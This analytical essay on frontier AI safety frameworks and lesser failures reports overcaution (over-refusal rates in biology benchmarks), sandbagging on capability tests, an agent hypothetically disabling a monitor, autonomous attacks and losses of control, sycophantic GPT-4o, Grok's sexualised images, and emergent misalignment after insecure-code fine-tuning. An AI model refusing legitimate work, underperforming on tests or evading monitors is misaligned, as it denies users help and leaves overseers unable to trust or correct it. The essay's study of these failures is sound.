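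The argument works only if p is high for lesser failures, meaning that courts and customers often make the developer pay for them. Whether they do is a factual question, and the answer is far from obvious. Someone who wastes an afternoon on a false answer will rarely sue, and a user who enjoys flattery has no wish to leave. If victims make the developer pay in only one case in a hundred, it bears 1% of the cost of those failures, a smaller share than the 5% it bears in the catastrophe. The developer would then have only a weak incentive to prevent lesser failures as well as catastrophic ones.

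An example from car safety supports both sides. Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, observe that people drove mass-produced cars for more than fifty years before the three-point seat belt was invented. They argue that a society can tolerate such gaps when there is a limit to how bad the resulting tragedies can be, as there is with car crashes and may not be with AI. However, carmakers faced lawsuits and demanding customers throughout those fifty years, and many people died before seat belts became standard. Such pressure can work too slowly to save many people, even when society as a whole survives.

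### Stopping a release is a drastic remedy

Keeping a model off the market deprives all its users of its benefits, including any safety improvements over the model it would replace, so it would be a strange response to a fault that wastes a few people's time. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls delaying deployment "costly and usually unnecessary", although its writer is generally critical of the company. Even for catastrophic risks, OpenAI would halt development only for models at the Critical level.

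Companies that will not promise to stop alone over a possible catastrophe are unlikely to promise it over a lesser harm such as flattery. In the May 2025 version of its policy, Anthropic described a public commitment, dating from 2023, not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Since 2026 it has no longer promised to hold back regardless of what other companies do. It now argues that if one developer paused while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. OpenAI also allows itself to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that it says so publicly and remains more protective than the rival.

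But a duty can be binding without requiring drastic action. Even halts vary in scope. In August 2026, Axios reported, OpenAI had paused one kind of training for two weeks and was keeping its largest planned run of that kind on hold. It had also stopped many research tasks involving Astra or cybersecurity until they met a tougher security standard. For lesser failures, a developer could commit to much smaller steps, such as removing an agent's permission to delete backups until engineers fix a fault, or undoing an update that made a chatbot more flattering. It could also promise to publish how often a failure occurs and to repair it by a fixed date. Such a promise is binding if the company can't drop it when it becomes inconvenient, however small the remedy.

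Anthropic already uses an intermediate kind of commitment for catastrophic risks. Its Frontier Safety Roadmaps contain goals that are not "hard commitments", but the company says it will openly grade its progress against them. The same method could also be used for less severe harms. The worry about acting alone is also weaker for smaller repairs. If Anthropic makes its agents ask before deleting a database, it doesn't give the lead in AI to a less careful company. It could lose some customers by making Claude less flattering, which is the same problem on a smaller scale, but it could survive that loss while it waits for rivals to follow.

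### Intolerance of small errors can make models useless

Refusing is often the easiest way for a model to avoid doing harm, so a developer under pressure to eliminate every small failure may make its safeguards too broad. The model then refuses harmless requests, a problem called over-refusal. Since harmful requests are rare, even an accurate filter can block far more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a filter stops 99% of those while wrongly blocking 1% of the others. Out of a million requests, it stops 99 harmful ones and about 10,000 harmless ones. That may be acceptable if each harmful request could lead to an epidemic, but it clearly isn't if each would only produce a rude remark.

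Over-refusal on general requests is now rare, at least in the usual tests. One of these, XSTest, has 250 safe prompts that look like unsafe ones. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models on prompts from ten public test sets and found that the classic over-refusal tests are close to saturated, so they no longer distinguish between good models.

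Developers' own tests mostly suggest that a model can get better at refusing harmful requests without refusing many more legitimate ones, which is known as over-refusal. In August 2025, Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* reported that Claude Opus 4.1 refused harmful requests more reliably than Opus 4, while their over-refusal rates, 0.08% and 0.05%, were within the margin of error. The rate then rose to 0.23% for Opus 4.5, against 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5, according to *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*. Most of the wrongful refusals were in areas such as chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking. By July 2026, Anthropic reported that Opus 5 had among the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. The trade-off persists in some fields, however. In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused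 more legitimate ones.

AI models can refuse a very large share of legitimate biology requests. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) contains 47 sets of three requests for help with designing proteins. The requests in each set describe the same task but have different targets. The benign version concerns an ordinary human protein, the borderline version a protein from a dangerous germ such as tuberculosis, and the "dual-use" version a toxin or a germ that could serve as a weapon. The researchers put every request to 19 models five times. Depending on the model, the share of requests flatly refused ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%.

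The project's online results, Applied Scientific Intelligence's *RefusalBench*, break the refusals down by risk. These are the figures for four of the models:

| Model | Benign requests refused | Borderline requests refused | Dual-use requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3% | 54% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4% | 3% | 17% |
| GLM-5 | 0% | 0% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33% | 91% | 100% |

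A model can refuse many requests without being good at recognising danger. Weidener and colleagues measure this recognition by subtracting the refusal rate for benign requests from the rate for dual-use ones. Grok 4.20 had the widest gap, at about 79 percentage points, although six models refused more often overall. The gap for Claude Opus 4.7 was 65% smaller than for its predecessors, and it was no better at spotting dual-use requests. The researchers all work for Applied Scientific Intelligence, which has had such refusals in its own work. A dual-use request can also come from a legitimate scientist. But benign requests about human proteins are a fair test of over-refusal, and a model that refuses a third of them is poorly suited to laboratory work.

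These results give little support to the claim that duties about small errors would make models useless. Over-refusal is heaviest in biology, where developers are guarding against mass death. Almost all of Anthropic's refusals in the study carried the same reason code, which the researchers take as a sign of a few standard refusals rather than case-by-case reasoning by the model. That would fit with Anthropic's filters against chemical and biological weapons, from which it exempts some trusted users. If so, biologists are being refused because of caution about catastrophe. Those refusals may well be worth accepting, but a developer can't attribute them to rules about minor faults such as flattery.

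Many lesser failures also can't be fixed by making a model refuse more. PocketOS, for example, needed an agent that would work on databases but ask before deleting them. A duty to measure and repair failures also allows for some failures to happen. A developer could count over-refusal as one of the failures it must measure, so that it couldn't improve its record by making the model refuse everything.

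### Do the frameworks prevent catastrophe?

All five arguments assume that focusing on severe harm makes such harm less likely. Collman and colleagues doubt that this focus has had that effect. They wrote their review for a series published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, though pieces in the series express only their authors' views. The review covered five frameworks, including Anthropic's from March 2025, Google DeepMind's from February 2025 and OpenAI's original version from 2023.

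Collman and colleagues mainly object that the companies list the dangers they can foresee and guard against each one, but don't estimate the total risk. To do that, a company would have to ask how likely it is to have missed a dangerous capability altogether, how likely its tests are to overlook one it does know about, and how much danger remains after its safeguards. They compare the task to crossing a minefield. The companies try to avoid the mines they can detect and do some work on better detectors, but have hardly any plan for the mines that no detector finds. NASA, by contrast, frequently publishes estimates of the chance of catastrophic failure, along with the levels of risk at which it would stop.

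Thresholds are especially unreliable when they depend on capability tests. If a model fails to complete a cyberattack in a test, its developer learns only that nobody got it to succeed on that occasion. A better prompt or further training might bring out the ability later, and a capable enough model might deliberately do badly. The developer can therefore place a dangerous model below the threshold.

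Anthropic said in its 2025 policy that it recognised the potential risks of highly persuasive models but did not understand the capability well enough to include it in its commitments. Collman and colleagues reply that Anthropic could have justified the omission by showing that persuasion was very unlikely to lead to catastrophe, but not by saying that it did not know. The same objection applies to any failure that a developer leaves below the severity line because nobody has yet worked out how it could lead to mass harm.

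Some of this criticism is out of date. OpenAI has replaced the framework that the review covered, and the 2025 version addresses models that misbehave inside the company, which the old one barely mentioned. Anthropic's Risk Reports now explain whether the company thinks the benefits of its models justify the overall risk, and it aims to have outsiders review the reports. But it has not committed to quantifying that risk.

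Newer criticism questions whether developers follow their own rules. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first OpenAI model to reach the High level in cybersecurity. Safety experts claimed that OpenAI then failed to apply the safeguards against misalignment that its framework required, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026). OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that could also operate independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability.

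The wording allows both readings. OpenAI lists the safeguards as a requirement for High models in wide internal use, but it mentions long-range autonomy when describing the danger they address. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had described the intended meaning as unclear. The models that attacked Hugging Face reportedly worked autonomously for days, so Fortune concluded that they would seem to meet even OpenAI's narrower condition. If the document's strictest rules are this open to interpretation, the contrast between binding duties above the line and loose ones below it is smaller than it looks.

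Collman and colleagues think extinction is the most likely result if anyone builds superintelligence with current knowledge, and they would want companies to do far more to prevent it. But their criticism weakens the argument from limited attention. If a developer says it left out lesser failures so that it could handle catastrophic risks properly, it should be able to show that it is doing so.

### Priority or exemption

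A developer that gives catastrophe priority deals with it first, spends more on each case and accepts costlier remedies. It can still have some binding duty to address lesser failures. Exempting lesser failures removes that duty, and needs a stronger argument than giving catastrophe priority does.

A developer has an excellent reason to give priority to harms that it would get no second chance to prevent. It has to act before there is any evidence of actual harm, and it can be less cautious about failures that it can correct. But this reasoning also counts against exempting the developer from responsibility for lesser failures, because it depends on somebody noticing and correcting them. If the developer has no duty to do so, it cannot rely on that correction to justify its threshold.

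Developers have limited attention, which is a reason to deal with severe harms first. It would justify exempting them from responsibility for lesser failures only if work on those failures took people or time that they could not replace. The cost of stopping a release is a reason to reserve that remedy for severe harm, but developers can still have a duty to investigate lesser failures, report them publicly or fix them. The danger that models will refuse too many harmless requests rules out zero tolerance, but few people who want stricter duties need to defend zero tolerance.

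Of the five claims, only the claim that others already guard against lesser failures could justify an exemption by itself. If courts, regulators and customers already made developers bear most of the cost of those failures, a binding commitment in a safety policy would add little. If they don't, a developer that exempts lesser failures is relying on outside checks that don't exist.

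## Everyday failures below the line

A developer can fully comply with a catastrophe-based safety policy and still release a model that harms many people slightly or a few people severely. The criticism is that such a policy gives the developer no grounds to delay or withdraw a model that does widespread lesser harm. Developers may still address lesser harm, and even withdraw a model because of it, but withdrawal then depends on executives' judgment at the time, which may change when a rival has just launched a better model.

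### Who makes the criticism

In *Missed Opportunities to Address Real Risks*, Marsh criticised the British government for devoting its AI Safety Summit of November 2023 to catastrophic "frontier" risks. Marsh was head of tech research at AlgorithmWatch, a group that tracks how automated decisions about welfare, credit and policing affect people. He argued that attention is a form of power, and that people worried about catastrophe already had well-funded organisations, interested journalists and friends in the industry. Technology companies had spent €113 million in a year lobbying the EU, while the European AI & Society Fund, a major backer of civil society groups working on AI, spent about €2 million a year on advocacy. Marsh accepted that governments should consider speculative risks to national security, but he wanted them to counterbalance interests that were already well funded.

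The two sums aren't directly comparable, since one covers a whole industry and the other a single fund. Several of Marsh's examples also have nothing to do with model misbehaviour. He mentioned Kenyan workers who earned $2 an hour or less labelling toxic text for ChatGPT, and a Google data centre that might worsen drought in part of Chile. A policy on when to release a model is the wrong place to deal with either. But his point about attention does apply inside a company, where a lonely user misled by a chatbot has much less access to leadership than a government worried about pathogens.

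Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) calls on Congress to give chatbot companies a duty of care. Companies would have to take precautions against reasonably foreseeable harm to minors, test for it and publish the results. No federal law specifically requires such tests, although 86% of American children aged 9 to 17 use or interact with AI. The group distrusts voluntary promises because companies gain from keeping users engaged. It cites leaked documents showing that Meta was training chatbots to message users first to "improve re-engagement and user retention". A stricter frontier safety framework would not satisfy the group, because a company could relax it again.

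*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) supports part of the criticism. The researchers scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, Cohere's lowest, at 8%, and the median was 18%. The researchers accept that the frameworks are about catastrophe and don't fault them for leaving out flattery or self-harm. However, most companies scored near zero for commitments to look for previously unknown risks, because they concentrate on categories chosen in advance, such as weapons and cyberattacks. A company that looks only in those categories may overlook a new kind of harm even after it has become very large.

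### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The cause lay in how OpenAI trains its models. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people often prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial separately, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

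In OpenAI's review before the launch, the safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by a malicious user and the model's answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI also tested for deception and for hallucination (stating falsehoods as fact), but mainly to track its progress. It had no release test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time and its Model Spec discouraged the behaviour. The small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, but some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

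OpenAI put the users' approval ahead of the testers' doubts and launched the update. It later called this "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April its staff could clearly see the problem, and they changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

OpenAI had published its new Preparedness Framework that same month, but nothing in it applied to the decision. Flattery isn't a capability the framework tracks, and OpenAI checked for severe risks only in models that might be at the frontier. A change to an existing model's personality hardly put this one in that group. The Model Spec did apply, but OpenAI could release a model that departed from it. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* compared the launch with OpenAI's public safety promises and concluded that the company had released the update too early. Such promises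 can matter legally because consumer protection law forbids companies from deceiving their customers, but that law doesn't specify which tests a chatbot must pass.

The rollback counts partly against the critics, because OpenAI withdrew a model within days over a lesser failure, though no framework required it to. But this was an easy case, because the fault was obvious and the old version was ready to use. The decision to launch is more revealing. If the testers had suspected that the model could automate cyberattacks, the framework would have required OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group to judge the evidence and recommend safeguards. But they suspected only that it was unpleasantly eager to please, and no rule required OpenAI to weigh their doubts against good approval figures.

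OpenAI drew much the same lesson. It promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when its only evidence was rough measurements or testers' impressions. This concession is important because it shows that a leading developer thinks release conditions for lesser failures are workable. However, OpenAI made the promise in a blog post, did not say how much sycophancy would block a launch, and has not added the promise to its Preparedness Framework.

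### Grok's images of real people

In late December 2025 and January 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok, xAI's chatbot, to alter photographs of real women, and in some cases children, to show them in bikinis or less. Grok made the pictures and posted them publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days. xAI first limited the public image tool to paying subscribers, and later said it had blocked edits showing real people in revealing clothes.

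xAI's Risk Management Framework was no obstacle to any of this. It dealt with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and although xAI had made release depend partly on how often a model lied under pressure, a perfectly honest model could still undress strangers. The company's acceptable use policy did forbid pornographic depictions of real people. But that rule addressed users, and a picture of a woman in a bikini might not count as pornography, however humiliating she finds it.

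Laws on online platforms mattered more. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation under the Online Safety Act, and the European Commission opened one under the Digital Services Act. These laws applied readily because Grok was part of a social network where millions of people could see its images. They apply less readily when a company offers the same image generator as a separate app and users share the images privately.

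The case also shows that misbehaviour can be hard to separate from misuse. Many of the users meant to degrade the women in the photographs, which suggests misuse, but Grok also complied with crude requests that made no attempt to trick its safeguards, so xAI had either designed it to comply or failed to stop it. The company could prevent the harm with one change to the model, while enforcing a usage policy meant finding and banning users one at a time after they had posted the pictures. A usage policy is a poor substitute for a condition the model must meet before release when the model makes abuse this easy.

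### Meta's rules for its chatbots

In August 2025, Reuters reported on a leaked Meta document of more than 200 pages that told staff and contractors what the company's chatbots were allowed to say. The rules allowed a chatbot to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child, but not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Legal, policy and engineering staff had approved the rules. Meta confirmed the document was genuine, said the passages on children were mistaken and inconsistent with its policies, and removed them after Reuters asked about them.

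Meta's Frontier AI Framework did not cover this case because it addresses only catastrophic outcomes. The applicable rules were in the leaked document, which was Meta's behaviour specification, similar to OpenAI's Model Spec, and it permitted the conduct that people objected to. Developers often say such specifications are the proper place to address lesser failures, but a specification protects users only if the behaviour it prescribes is good, and outsiders can judge that only if they can read it.

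A chatbot's flirting with a child counts as misbehaviour even though Meta had approved it under these rules, because the company disowned the passages as soon as it had to explain them. It had to explain them only because they leaked. Publishing a behaviour specification is valuable even when nobody can enforce it, because a company is less likely to write a rule it would be ashamed to defend.

### How small rates become large numbers

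Only a small share of ChatGPT conversations are about suicide, but ChatGPT has a great many users. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives three estimates of the share of users who show signs of serious trouble in a given week. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* multiplied these estimates by the roughly 800 million people who then used ChatGPT each week.

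| What the conversations show | Share of weekly users | People per week |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The rows overlap, because one person can show several of these signs, so they don't add up to three million people. OpenAI warned that the figures are also uncertain, because a small error in detecting something rare has a large effect on the result. Suppose that 1,000 people in every million are planning suicide, and that a detector finds 800 of them. If it also wrongly flags 0.07% of everyone else, that adds about 700 people. The measured rate would be 0.15%, but nearly half of the people flagged were not planning suicide.

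More importantly, the table counts people who brought their troubles to the chatbot, and it doesn't show that the chatbot made anyone's troubles worse. The number of people a model fails each week is the number of users, multiplied by the share of them in danger and by the chance that a user in danger gets a bad response. With 800 million users and 0.15% of them in danger, a failure rate of 1% would mean 12,000 people a week, and a rate of 0.1% would mean 1,200.

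OpenAI has published s but not f. It reported that the October 2025 version of GPT-5 behaved as desired in 91% of more than 1,000 test conversations about self-harm and suicide, compared with 77% for the previous version. But it chose those conversations because they were hard, so we can't infer much about ordinary use from the remaining 9%. What counts as "desired" is also partly a matter of opinion. Clinicians who rated the model's responses on mental health, emotional reliance and suicide agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

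OpenAI did publish the change in f. It estimated that unsatisfactory responses about suicide and self-harm had become 65% less common in real use since it released the August version of GPT-5, so by its estimate the earlier rate was nearly three times the later one. Some of these responses may have fallen only slightly short of what OpenAI wanted, but the company evidently could make them much rarer, and did so within about ten weeks. No severity threshold required it to do this before releasing the August version, or by any particular date afterwards.

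Suppose 1,200 people a week get a bad response, and one in a thousand of them dies as a result. That would be about 62 deaths a year, which is above California's threshold of 50 for a catastrophe, but the deaths would not count as one because they would be separate incidents.

The same chatbot might also save more than 62 people by persuading them to call a helpline or a friend. That is a strong reason to keep it on the market, but it doesn't excuse failures the developer could fix, just as a hospital's successful operations don't excuse it from washing its instruments.

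OpenAI does not appear to have updated its estimate of suicidal conversations since October 2025. On 30 October 2026 it promised a Community Safety Report, but the first will come out in early 2027 and will cover violence prevention, as Constantin reported in *ChatGPT teen safety* (2026). OpenAI said it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. It plans to update the report every six months, according to Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*.

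Teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and fewer than 2% of them talk to it for over three hours at a stretch, according to OpenAI's first report on teenagers, published earlier that October and covered in The Indian Express' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*. This is reassuring about the typical teenager, but 2% of a million teenage users is 20,000, and they are probably the ones a parent should worry about most.

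### The developers' reply

Developers reply that they handle these harms elsewhere. OpenAI's public policy agenda, published in June (OpenAI, 2026), has separate headings for the safety of frontier models and the safety of young people. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) describes safety work at every stage, from filtering training data to testing models before release and monitoring how people use them afterwards. On this view, the absence of suicide from the Preparedness Framework isn't a sign of neglect, because OpenAI addresses it in other safety work.

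OpenAI has done the most for teenagers. In August 2026 it launched a separate version of ChatGPT for them, with stronger protections and more parental controls. OpenAI automatically places users in this version if they give an age from 13 to 17 or if its system estimates that they are under 18, according to its *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). Since July, it has alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence. In October it announced that ChatGPT would stop giving teenagers practical information about weapons and security systems, even when a question looked harmless.

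OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) adds that keeping teenagers away from AI would leave them less prepared to use an important technology, and reports that nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it in a given week for learning, information, skills or productivity. This is a fair reason to prefer safeguards to a ban. It is less relevant to whether safeguards should be required before release, because a teenager who waits three months for a safe version loses very little.

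The reply is right that different harms need different documents. Specialists in adolescent psychology should write the rules on self-harm, and a company may need to revise those rules every few weeks as it learns how teenagers talk to a chatbot. A framework that takes a year to revise would be too slow for this. OpenAI also tightened its rules on weapons without waiting for a new version of the Preparedness Framework, which suggests that keeping usage rules separate from the framework can help a company act faster.

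The evidence on whether the protections work is mixed. OpenAI reported that teenagers took a break or ended the chat within five minutes in nearly half of the conversations where a reminder to take a break appeared. Many conversations would have ended in that time anyway, so the figure means little without a comparison group that saw no reminder.

The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) rates ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18. The institute, part of the child-safety group Common Sense Media, tested more than 4,000 prompts before and after the teenage version launched. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual roleplay, but when testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, no alert reached the parent. Some protections got worse with the new version. The institute asked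 OpenAI to stop marketing the product and to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until it could offer them a safe version.

OpenAI disputed the findings. Its spokesperson told reporters that linking two accounts and activating the alerts could take hours, so much of the testing might have finished before the alerts were working. Common Sense Media replied that some of its accounts had been linked long enough and that none of those had produced a timely alert. The Indian Express reports that alerts arrived only for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics. A test on so few accounts can't establish how often the alerts fail for real families. But even if OpenAI is right, a parent who links an account during a crisis may have no working alerts for hours.

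### How binding the other documents are

The developers' reply would succeed if their other documents bound them about as tightly as the frameworks do. The table compares the two kinds of document on four points. It describes OpenAI's documents because OpenAI has published the most about lesser failures. The fines, however, apply to any large developer's framework under California law.

| Document | Can it stop a release? | Are results published? | Does anyone outside check? | What follows a breach? |
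|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier safety framework | Yes, on paper | Yes, for major models | To a limited extent | A possible fine in California |
| Behaviour specification | Only through OpenAI's separate promise of May 2025 | In part | Anyone can compare it with the model's behaviour | OpenAI decides |
| Usage policy | No | Some reports on misuse | Very little | The customer may lose access |
| Teenage and mental health protections | Possibly, but with no published pass mark | Figures chosen by OpenAI | Child-safety groups, uninvited | OpenAI decides |

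The largest difference is that the Preparedness Framework has the power, on paper, to stop a release. OpenAI has moved slightly towards this for mental health. Its standard safety testing already covered suicide and self-harm, and in October 2025 it added tests for emotional reliance and other mental health emergencies. But it did not give a minimum score, so a launch team can still decide that either 77% or 91% is good enough.

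Publication is a more mixed case. OpenAI's estimates of suicidal conversations are unusually frank, and no law required it to release them. But it can choose what to release and when. It also warned that later measurements might not be comparable with these, because it keeps changing its methods. Outsiders can't tell from a single year's figure whether ChatGPT is getting safer for people in distress. Committing to publish the same measure every six months, even when it gets worse, would take little effort and resolve much of this problem.

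Outside checks are weak for both kinds of document. Stelling and colleagues found that seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a dedicated risk executive was also zero. Lesser failures may be easier to check, because anyone with a test account can look for them. A charity can test whether ChatGPT recommends a helpline to a suicidal teenager, but it can't safely or legally test whether a model will help with a pathogen.

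Some outside assessments also grade the two kinds of risk separately. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which has 33 indicators across six domains, puts current harms and safety frameworks in separate domains. This is more informative than a single grade, because a company could have an excellent plan for preventing bioweapons misuse and also have a chatbot that encourages delusions. Stelling and colleagues grade only the frameworks, and they assess what companies have written rather than what they do, so a parent could not use a high score to judge whether a chatbot is safe for a child.

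The consequences of a breach differ mainly because of law. Under SB 53, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of the framework that the act requires it to publish, although it is unclear what would count as a violation. The sum is small for a company of this size, but a fine is at least an official finding that the company broke its commitments. OpenAI faces no comparable consequence when a model departs from the Model Spec, as it admits its current models do. California has begun to close this gap with another law, SB 243, which requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Families have also sued over chatbot deaths, but courts usually hear such cases long after the chatbot's release.

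The fines may give developers a reason to keep lesser failures out of their frameworks. If OpenAI moved its promise about sycophancy from a blog post into the document that SB 53 covers, a regulator might be able to fine it for breaking the promise, so a cautious lawyer would advise leaving it where it is. The frameworks are also loosely worded. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" about major steps like pausing development, and often don't make clear who makes the final decision. Copying that language into a policy on self-harm would add very little. A binding rule would need a measure, a level the model must reach, and a named person who can refuse the launch if it doesn't.

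## Whether lesser failures warn of catastrophe or cause it

A developer that cared only about preventing catastrophe could acknowledge that flattery and bad advice hurt many people and still exclude these failures from its strictest policy. That makes sense only if lesser failures have little to do with catastrophic ones. If lesser failures predict or cause catastrophic ones, a developer that tolerates everything below its severity threshold is tolerating the early stages of the harm it meant to prevent.

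### Warning, shared cause and direct cause

The claim that small failures lead to large ones can mean three things. The weakest version is that developers whose models often misbehave in minor ways are more likely to suffer a catastrophe, for whatever reason. A stronger version is that the two have a shared cause, such as a fault in how a company trains its models. The strongest is that a lesser failure directly causes a catastrophe. For example, an agent might switch off a monitor, harming nobody, and days later another agent might attack a power grid without anyone noticing because the monitor is still off.

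A developer's responsibilities differ under each of these versions. If lesser failures are only a warning, the developer needs to count them, but suppressing them one at a time doesn't make a catastrophe less likely. If lesser failures and catastrophes share a cause, the developer has to find and repair it. If lesser failures directly cause catastrophes, the developer's catastrophe policy should cover them, however little harm each one does.

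Near misses, which could easily have done far more harm, deserve the most attention. Most lesser failures aren't near misses. A chatbot that overpraises a man's poems, for example, isn't close to killing thousands of people. The harmful Python package that one of Anthropic's models published is a better example of a near miss, because Anthropic controlled neither how quickly scanners caught it nor how many times it was downloaded. A failure is more alarming when luck or strangers kept the harm small than when the developer's own safeguard did, because the developer can't count on luck or strangers the next time.

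### Heinrich's ratio and the Texas City refinery

Safety engineers have argued for almost a century about how small accidents relate to large ones. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, estimated that for every accident that caused a major injury, 29 caused minor injuries and 300 caused no injury. Many managers concluded that they could prevent deaths by reducing the number of small accidents.

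Critics doubt both the numbers and the conclusion. The safety consultant Fred Manuele pointed out that Heinrich's original records are missing, so nobody can check the ratio, and that Heinrich described it differently in different editions. Later researchers found different ratios in other data. More importantly, a ratio between two kinds of accident doesn't show that reducing one will reduce the other. Heinrich himself limited the ratio to accidents of the same kind, a condition managers often forgot.

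Suppose a refinery has 1,000 small accidents a year. Of these, 990 are slips and cuts that could never cause an explosion, and ten are gas leaks that each have a 1% chance of causing one. The refinery can expect an explosion about once every ten years. The managers then halve slips and cuts by providing better boots and gloves, but they also reduce maintenance, and the number of leaks doubles. The refinery looks safer because total accidents fall from 1,000 to 515, but the expected rate of explosions doubles to one every five years.

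BP made a similar mistake. In March 2005, an explosion at its refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured about 180. An independent panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, reported in 2007 that BP had taken improving injury rates as a sign that its refineries were also controlling the risk of fires and explosions. Preventing everyday injuries is a different problem, and BP had managed it much better. The US Chemical Safety Board found that there had been more relevant warnings. In the decade or so before the disaster, the same part of the refinery had at least eight serious incidents, most of them releases of flammable vapour.

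A developer could repeat BP's error by adding up all its models' failures. Flattering answers and wrongful refusals would vastly outnumber escapes from test environments, so the total could fall while escapes became more common. Developers therefore have good reason to track catastrophic risk separately, as frontier safety frameworks do. But the vapour releases at Texas City were lesser failures too, and a company that investigated only serious harm would have ignored its best warning. The releases were informative, regardless of how many people they hurt, because they involved the equipment and the vapour that could explode. The closest counterpart for an AI developer is probably a model that gets round a control, hides what it is doing or gains access it shouldn't have, even if it damages nothing.

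Counting such events isn't enough to measure the danger. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that the 80 or more losses of control in California's complaint were reported by OpenAI itself and are not separately confirmed cyberattacks. If each of 80 independent events had a one in 100 chance of becoming a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be about 55%. At one in 10,000 each, it would be under 1%. To tell which figure is closer to the truth, an investigator has to know what the agents did each time and what stopped them.

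It is harder to tell whether flattery or cheating on a coding test could lead to catastrophe or has little to do with it. Engineers can trace the pipes in a refinery, but nobody can yet trace most of a model's faults through its billions of parameters, so researchers have looked for the connection by experiment.

### Models trained to write insecure code

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, training it further on a small set of 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't tell the user. They then asked the model questions that had nothing to do with programming. In some of its answers, it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for eradicating humanity (recounted in Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, 2026). Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment,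 because nothing in the training examples mentioned such ideas.

The researchers also trained models on two other sets of examples, one with secure code and one with insecure code that the user had requested for a harmless reason, such as teaching a class. Neither set made the models broadly misaligned. So insecure code was not enough by itself, and it seems to have mattered that the original examples showed an assistant deceiving its user.

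The best-known figure from this work is that the model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time. It comes from eight questions the researchers picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. On the 48 questions they had chosen in advance, the rate was 6% (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*). That rate would still be intolerable in a product with hundreds of millions of users.

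Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and found the same effect. Training on insecure code raised misalignment by 13 percentage points on their own test, in which models complete neutral sentences such as one about being betrayed by a friend, and by 23 points on a test of deception. Their results for other models were much weaker. They trained 12 open models twice each, and only two became misaligned both times and three more once.

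This counts against treating every bad habit as the start of something worse, but it is less reassuring about leading developers' models. Both models that failed consistently had more than 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and larger models tended to deteriorate more. Models that were better aligned at the start also deteriorated more, although the researchers acknowledge that this may reflect a general sensitivity to fine-tuning. The leading companies' best models are probably both large and well aligned at the start.

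The timing of the effect also weakens the link between the small failure and the large one. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model as it trained. In five of the seven cases where misalignment appeared, an earlier copy had learned at least 90% of the task, which was writing insecure code, and was not measurably misaligned in other ways. A model can apparently learn a narrow fault without becoming more widely misaligned if its developer stops training in time.

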